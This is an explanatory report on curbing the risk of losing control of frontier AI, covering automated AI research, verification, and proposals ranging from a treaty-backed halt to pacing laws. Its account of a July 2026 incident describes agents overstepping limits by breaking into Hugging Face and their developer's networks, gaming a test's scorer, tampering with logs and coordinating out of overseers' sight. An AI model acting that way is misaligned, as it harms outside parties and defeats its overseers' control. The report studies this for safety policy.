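# Can the risk of losing control of AI be reduced if development cannot be halted and compliance is hard to verify?

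## What loss of control is and what a restriction would have to do

In AI safety, loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot reliably correct or stop them. It can be brief and local, as when a company's software agents do something forbidden for some days before anyone notices. Researchers worry most about a lasting loss of control, in which people remain unable to correct highly capable systems. The worry centres on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them.

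Many researchers, and since 2026 the heads of leading AI companies, believe that frontier AI is advancing faster than the means of keeping it under human control. The most direct remedy would be to stop building more capable systems until those means catch up. But many of them think a worldwide stop is politically infeasible. A state that limits its own developers also cannot easily check that its rivals do the same. The question is how far anyone can reduce the risk despite these two problems.

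Misuse is a separate danger from loss of control. When a criminal has a model write malware, the model does what he asked, and the harm comes from the request. Developers defend against misuse by screening users, training models to refuse certain requests and guarding the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies them has the model. These defences do little when the system itself departs from its instructions, which can happen even if its developer is competent and means well. Both dangers depend on the model's capabilities, since the same hacking skill could help a criminal or a system acting against its instructions.

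### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models ran as agents, taking actions on a computer step by step with little human direction. OpenAI intended to keep them off the internet, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they reached it and broke into the systems of outside companies.

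Most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI had built only for internal use. On 9 July one agent took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and searched it for answers to the test. The agents then turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over several days they ran code on dozens of its servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Between 13 and 19 July agents also got into OpenAI's own networks and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents. OpenAI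 reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour as outside organisations. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on six days of work at OpenAI's premises and found a much larger event than the public had supposed. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had set to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators counted users of the board only for 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident, so the figure of 1,200 leaves out the later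 days inside OpenAI's own network.

The agents were only trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and nearly all the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reported that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked on the whole test. They spent the following days looking for ways to trick the scorer into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs. According to OpenAI, in many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the scorer also checked how an agent reached its answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, and none of these efforts improved the agents' scores. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued, while others withdrew for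 that reason.

The case fits the definition for about ten days. No human directed the attack, the agents had gone well outside their task, and OpenAI could not stop the attack because it had not noticed it. Once staff noticed, they shut down the test runs, so this was a lapse of control that people could end. The reports describe agents that gathered access and credentials of general use to the group, but trace the attack to the pursuit of a test score and do not describe a system that set out to escape human control permanently.

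The test conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI left out many of the protections it applies to its public products. It later found that its production set-up could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company judged in hindsight that better monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But people had also seen warning signs. An internal team saw some of the forbidden activity in late May, and the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what it meant.

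The July episode was not isolated. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported agents that broke out of test environments in order to cheat, and METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies, as The Decoder noted. The model chiefly responsible in July was never on sale, which is the most awkward fact for anyone designing a restriction, because a rule that applied only to released products would not have covered it.

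OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It quarantined the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the newest models it meant to release. At the end of August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

### How developers build a model, and why the work is speeding up

Developing a frontier model takes four inputs: compute, data, algorithms and staff. Compute is the computing power used to train or run models, most of it from specialised chips in data centres. Developers measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Data includes text, images and, increasingly, practice tasks with answers that a program can check. Algorithms are the methods that turn data and compute into a capable model. Staff devise those methods, test them in experiments and decide what goes into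 the next large run. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, first so that the model predicts its data well and then, in reinforcement learning, so that it succeeds more often at the practice tasks. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work.

AI companies now use their finished models to do part of their staff's work. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes how its own work changed. Until 2023, people wrote the code and documents. Then they pasted in short snippets from chatbots, then agents began to write and edit whole files, and now agents work with a good deal of autonomy. Using AI systems to design, train and test new AI systems is called automated AI research. If those new systems did the same, and did it better, the result would be a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement.

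METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much AI is speeding up AI development. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and went through internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that on well-specified tasks the company's models were getting better at roughly double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. They guessed, with what they called substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. They found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important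 parts of model training, though researchers spoke of early signs that it soon might.

The public part of the case rests on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's score on the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR says this gap could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

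Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But no outsider can check that finding, because Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out.

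If the overall rate of progress doubles, the researchers' own work must have sped up by much more. Cotra, a METR researcher who took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence, estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose each had supplied half of past growth. If total growth doubles while compute grows as before, methods must now improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra takes a range of two to three. Finding better methods requires both labour and compute for experiments, and if these matter about equally, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of labour. Labour must then have sped up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.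 Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which brings Cotra's estimate to perhaps ten times, close to the twelve that some Anthropic staff report informally.

Cotra acknowledges that several steps in that argument are weak. Kwa (2026), also of METR, started instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR dispute this inference, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Cotra also argues that if faster research yields better AI, which speeds up research again, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. The public evidence is too thin to support that forecast, but it does make a substantial speed-up in research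 likely.

Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for this development at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold by then. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It said it based this judgment on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

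If capabilities that would have arrived in two years arrive in one, people have half as long to learn how to test, monitor and correct the systems that have them, and legislators and diplomats have half as long to agree on rules. AI can also speed up safety research, but how much depends on whether models are as good at judgement as they are at problems with checkable answers. The second of METR's November findings is relevant to this.

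METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long skilled people took when they attempted it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The same models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful; the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Much safety research is more like these tasks than like coding, so automation may help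 it less than it helps the AI development that safety research is meant to keep up with.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people. The doubling time could also change if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

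Equal proportional increases in task length also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

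Benchmark results may also overstate what models can do in an office. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The METR-based estimates for the length of the tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The ratios are rough because the tasks differ in kind, but they are a good reason not to read "27 hours" as a claim that a model can replace an employee for most of a working week.

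### The terms of a restriction

To give safety work more time, a restriction would have to slow at least one of the four inputs, or the rate at which developers combine them, at every developer near the frontier. It would also have to cover both internal models and products.

A halt is a ban on developing more capable AI until agreed conditions are met. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. OpenAI's pause after July was pacing by a single company, which chose the terms and could end it at will. Such an arrangement is rarely enough between rivals, who also need verification and enforcement. Verification means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is keeping to a rule. Enforcement is what the other parties do to one that breaks the rule.

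METR's stay at Anthropic suggests how hard verification is even when the company being checked cooperates. Anthropic invited the evaluators in, but readers of the result still have to take the central evidence on trust. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. A state that wanted to inspect a rival's laboratories would start without this cooperation.

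The inputs differ in how easily an outsider can see them. Chips are physical objects that fill large buildings and draw a great deal of power, which is why many proposals begin with a compute threshold, a legal limit on the compute a training run may use before the developer must report it, seek approval or stop. A new training method can travel in a short document or in somebody's head. Whether a restriction could work therefore comes down to five questions:

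1. Can states find hidden projects? Limits on known data centres achieve little if a government can train models in one that nobody else knows about.
2. Can outsiders check declared activity? An inspector who knows where the chips are must still find out whether they are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one.
3. Can anyone limit research? Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed limit on compute weakens year by year.
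4. Would states comply? They would have to agree to limits in the first place, keep to them when cheating looked profitable, and punish those that did not.
5. What works without any of this? Some precautions need no treaty, because a company or a government can take them alone.

Proposed answers fall roughly into four camps. The first wants an international halt, with verification good enough for rivals to rely on. The second would let the technology keep improving, but at a pace that safety work can match. The third wants the leading developers and their governments to put pressure on rivals and keep their lead, meaning the time a follower would need to catch up. The fourth would leave development largely unrestricted and focus on helping society adapt to AI.

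## The case for a verified international halt

Advocates of a halt argue that people would probably be unable to control a superintelligence built with anything like present methods. Learning how to control it would take many years, and no country is far enough ahead of its rivals to stop alone for that long. The main powers would therefore have to stop together, under an agreement that let each check the others' compliance.

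Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes the full text of a draft treaty and a commentary on each article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence.

### The premises

Nobody can tell with certainty from a model's hundreds of billions of weights why it made a particular choice, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Scher and colleagues argue that developers already fail at much easier problems than controlling a superintelligence. Users can still get round a model's restrictions with careful wording, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a later example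 of such a failure.

However, OpenAI's staff could shut those agents down. Predicting a permanent loss of control from this sort of misbehaviour is an extrapolation that Scher and colleagues say they do not fully defend. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who takes the opposite view and believes it is possible to build AI safely.

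Supporters of a halt argue that it can be justified even if disaster is unlikely. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task. Governments already take strict precautions against far less likely disasters, such as nuclear accidents. The survey answers are opinions about machines nobody has built, so they cannot establish that the risk is 10 percent, but they show that the worry is common among specialists.

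The time safety research needs is just as uncertain. The central problem is alignment, or making an AI system's goals match those its developers intend. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They would plan for a halt lasting decades, since leaders can always end it early. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, also doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence.

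The main objection is that AI could do the research itself and compress those years into months. Scher and colleagues reply that early models may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones are more dangerous to build. Researchers would also have to trust the models they used, or find a way to get honest work from models they did not trust. METR's finding that models do worse on tasks that call for judgement supports this reply for now, but it does not show how long the weakness will last.

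The figures on national leads are firmer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Governments can try to lengthen a lead by denying rivals chips, but extending it from seven months to five years would make it more than eight times as long.

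The main objection to the remaining option, a joint halt, is political. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to one. *contra leicht on ai pauses* lists and tries to rebut the arguments of Leicht, a critic of pauses who expects that centrist politicians will not support one. Leicht also argues that any pause that did pass would probably bind only one country and lack both export controls and limits on AI that companies use internally, and considers such a pause worse than none.

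Scher and colleagues suggest starting with measures that need less political will. The two governments would first make a joint declaration and begin tracking chips, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. These steps would make a treaty easier to put into effect, but governments could stop at the early ones.

### The draft agreement, article by article

Under Article I, the parties promise not to build superintelligence and not to permit work that materially advances towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for this capability. The draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

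Article III opens the agreement to all states but gives control to the United States and China. They are the only initial members of an Executive Council, which acts by consensus and can admit others. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work, and either country can veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general may change the limits at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

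Article IV sets the limits on training. It uses a lower limit for post-training, which means further training of a model that already exists.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for post-training | Banned |
| Between 10²² FLOP and the ban | Developers must report the run in advance, use only approved methods and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
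| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The Technical Body may allow larger runs for purposes it judges safe, such as medicine, self-driving vehicles or safety tests.

Article V covers existing chips. Owners must place any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, in a facility that their government has declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each state must submit a register of these clusters with the location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips. It must update the register every 90 days and get approval before moving any chips.

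Sixteen H100s running efficiently would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. A small undeclared cluster could therefore be used for training in the monitored range, but reaching the banned range would be impractical. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to find.

Article VI extends the tracking to new chips, from the factory to the data centre. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips, and the council may cap total output so that no state can stockpile chips for a later rush to develop AI. Article VII lets inspectors check what the chips are doing by using cameras, measuring power and rerunning declared computations. If inspectors cannot be sure what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.

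Articles VIII and IX restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run over scattered sites, and improvements in AI chips. The parties must also prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. The articles still allow research on particular applications, such as drug discovery. To verify compliance, officials would interview researchers and place auditors in selected organisations.

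Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but think a limit on compute would fail without them. They use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut it by a factor of about seven. If this continued, people could eventually train a dangerous model on ordinary consumer computers.

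Article X relies mainly on each state's own intelligence services, and adds asylum for whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so while the United States and China are its only members, each could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the refusal hid a violation.

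Articles XI and XII provide first for requests for clarification, which a state must answer within five days, then for sanctions, and finally for "protective actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. The parties agree in advance not to treat proportionate protective actions as aggression.

Article XIII lets the Technical Body test newly trained models to see whether it should tighten the limits, and Article XIV lets the council amend the agreement. Article XV sets no end date for the agreement. A state may leave after twelve months' notice, but during that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

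### Why the limits sit below existing models

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Under the draft, companies and the public could go on using these models, and the ban would apply only to new training runs.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They therefore limit compute instead, at a level where they expect models to be safe. Many existing models have public weights that no government can recall, so a separate limit on post-training prevents people from greatly improving them. Arms control treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required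 the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

The low limit also leaves room for better methods, but improvements have already used up part of that room. If methods improved threefold a year after August 2025, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 would be as capable as one trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025. That is roughly the compute behind DeepSeek-R1, which was near the frontier when the team wrote. If AI has sped up research as much as METR estimates, the gain may be larger.

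A more serious problem is that the draft mainly controls training. In August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could advance AI research much. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can substantially automate AI development, a halt must also control inference, which requires more invasive checks. METR's guess that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that this point is close, even though models cannot yet do the most important parts of the work alone. A halt starting now would probably need rules on how companies use their existing models.

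### States outside the agreement

If one superintelligence anywhere could end human control, a single project outside the agreement could make everyone else's restraint pointless. MIRI acknowledges this in a separate post on countries that do not join. Careful states would slow down while reckless ones continued, and researchers might move to wherever their work was still legal. Members could also hide forbidden research by sending it abroad.

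MIRI proposes denying non-members the necessary hardware. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips, and TSMC makes almost all the processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies dominate the special memory that the chips need. A coalition that controlled these suppliers could cut off non-members, whose existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members would get access to supervised computing clusters and help with costs. States that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and then sanctions. If they moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would take the same protective actions against them as it would against a member.

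These measures should work well against a state with few chips of its own, provided China has joined. If China stayed out, it would be the most important outsider, and the coalition would have much less leverage over it because it is building its own chip industry.

The nuclear precedents also show that international pressure can fail. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge were not enough to stop it. The world has so far survived a few additional nuclear powers, but by MIRI's reasoning it could not tolerate even one rogue superintelligence. The draft therefore ultimately depends on members' willingness to use force.

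### Pause, negotiate, fall back

The AI Futures Project shares much of this argument but prefers a different agreement. According to Lifland, the group thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The group calls its preferred deal Plan A and uses Plan S for a halt like the one MIRI proposes. If negotiations fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless, the United States would move to Plan B. It would resume development, but only as fast as it must to avoid losing, while trying to slow China down.

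The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how the deal works. The two governments take joint control of new chips, trace existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit. They then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities step by step. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as able as the best human experts, and use it under heavy guard to work on alignment.

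Plan A is therefore closer to pacing than to a halt. It warns that a longer stop might not last. Astral Codex Ten points out that nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades before they lapsed, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted far less time. Better chips and methods would also make cheating easier each year. A government that had hidden 1.5 percent of its chips, the share the project expects inspectors to miss, might need somewhat more than a decade to build a decisively powerful AI with them. MIRI tries to remove part of this problem by banning research on better chips and methods, but Plan A says such a ban might require authoritarian measures.

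The fallback, Plan B, depends on the American lead, which the United States would use up if it first paused alone. With a lead of about seven months, negotiators would have only a few months before the United States had to choose between resuming development and falling behind, unless China slowed down too.

### Ending a halt

An agreement that halts development also needs a way to decide when development may resume. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for containing no actual decision procedures and calls it only half a deal. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting the halt they propose, though their draft leaves the details open. Alignment researchers might first need a record of success over several years and broad agreement that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments might also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally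 monitored project to continue the work.

Finke examined how treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer end. None of them specifies what achievement would make the treaty unnecessary. Their provisions on ending mostly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave.

If a condition for ending the halt is easy to check, it is often a poor measure of safety. A fixed end date is clear, but companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that more capable systems are safe, and anyone who wanted to prolong the halt could stage an accident. A panel of experts could assess safety directly, but governments might not accept its judgement of which risks matter most.

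Technical tests can also mislead. Finke describes a case in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful content, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Finke therefore recommends a halt of five years, during which a new international organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The member states would decide whether to accept them. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end.

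A state could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members would need time to respond if an outsider began building one. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice.

The two proposals also differ in what one state can block. Under MIRI's draft the halt continues by default, so either the United States or China could keep it in place by refusing to raise the limits. Finke's halt expires by default, so a state that wanted to resume could let it lapse by refusing both the conditions and an extension. A government confident of winning a race would find Finke's version easier both to sign and to leave.

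### Benefits and concentrated power

A halt would delay any benefits from more capable AI, for example in medicine. Astral Codex Ten adds that the risk of pandemics, nuclear war and other disasters would continue in the meantime, and that advanced AI might help prevent them. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up some benefits, but argue that people could keep using existing models, that researchers could still build specialised systems, and that extinction would end all benefits permanently.

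The AI Futures Project is more optimistic, and its scenario includes rapid economic growth and cures for various diseases in the 2030s. But those gains come from the more capable AI that Plan A allows, so the objection to a strict halt still stands. The losses from a strict halt grow each year it lasts, which is a strong reason to settle in advance how it could end.

Critics also fear that a halt would give governments too much power. Officials would know where all large chip clusters were, inspect training data and monitor where certain researchers worked. Two governments would hold the initial seats on the council and could deny chips to other countries. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could abuse these arrangements, and suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards.

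Their main reply is that continuing the race could concentrate power far more than a halt would. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a reason to prefer a halt to an unrestrained race. It is a much weaker reason to prefer a halt to slowing development, which would also need inspections but could bring some of the benefits sooner.

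## The case for slowing development without stopping it

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and forms of governance that could control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Dario Amodei signed, along with several other Anthropic co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Meta's AI unit. More than 1,300 people had signed by the time the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, analysed the letter.

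The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, and a government could do everything they asked without delaying any model. They feared that automated AI research could advance capabilities faster than people learned to understand or control them, and they said the tools for slowing it did not yet exist. As IFP points out, they gave no detailed justification for their claims, and their request would fit many different policies. Since then, Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI have published more specific plans.

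### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to slow AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of models. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown how a large group of misaligned agents could behave. The incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence of how such agents can behave, but the timescale is Amodei's guess.

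He proposed three steps, which need not come in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

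Researchers called for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks it made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can now study cheating and deception directly because current models do both. Amodei believes that if slowing down gave researchers even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

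Amodei's critics use this argument against him. If time becomes more valuable as models become more capable, a developer could always find a reason to build one more generation before slowing down, because time will be more valuable then. Amodei answers that the dangerous period has already begun.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on five principles. Lifland quotes many of the details:

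1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** Companies would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.
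5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government would limit how far capabilities could advance ahead of safety. Amodei sees promise in blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei would let the government stop any training run, internal use or commercial release that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. OpenAI never sold the research model chiefly responsible for the July attack, but such a law would have covered it. Officials would have to make disputed judgements, since nobody can yet measure these risks well. Lifland accepts this drawback because the alternative is to trust companies to judge the dangers of their own work.

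Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum, so that states could go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points.

### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

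The worry about authoritarian states is a strong argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but a weaker one against the joint halt that MIRI proposes, under which China would stop too. Amodei's objection would then depend on whether China would sign and whether each side could detect cheating by the other.

AI's benefits matter to Amodei personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Slowing development would delay such cures, but by less than a halt lasting decades would.

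The central disagreement is over whether careful development can make AI safe. Amodei thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes the right choices can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Careful work does reduce many of the faults of present models, but MIRI doubts it would be enough for a system far more capable than its makers, and success with weaker models cannot settle the question.

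Amodei's view of the risk also explains why a company that fears AI builds it. Anthropic hopes to start what he calls a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

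### Limiting the use of AI to build AI

Companies have long used AI to filter data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. Amodei wants a principled way to distinguish these routine uses from full recursive self-improvement, and suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

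Suppose a company finished training such a model on 1 January. Under a 60-day rule, its researchers would have to keep using older models for capabilities research until early March. Staff and outside evaluators could use that time to look for dangerous behaviour before the new model influenced its successor.

Companies often improve a model in many small steps, so the rule would have to define when training ends and how large an improvement starts a new waiting period. Inspectors would also have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, although the same experiment can serve both.

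Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on improving later ones. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. The delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

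### How perplexity could measure progress

A waiting period and a capability limit both require a way to tell how advanced a model is. Training compute is a poor guide when methods improve quickly. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, far less than outsiders had assumed.

In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity instead. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its perplexity is lower when it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next.

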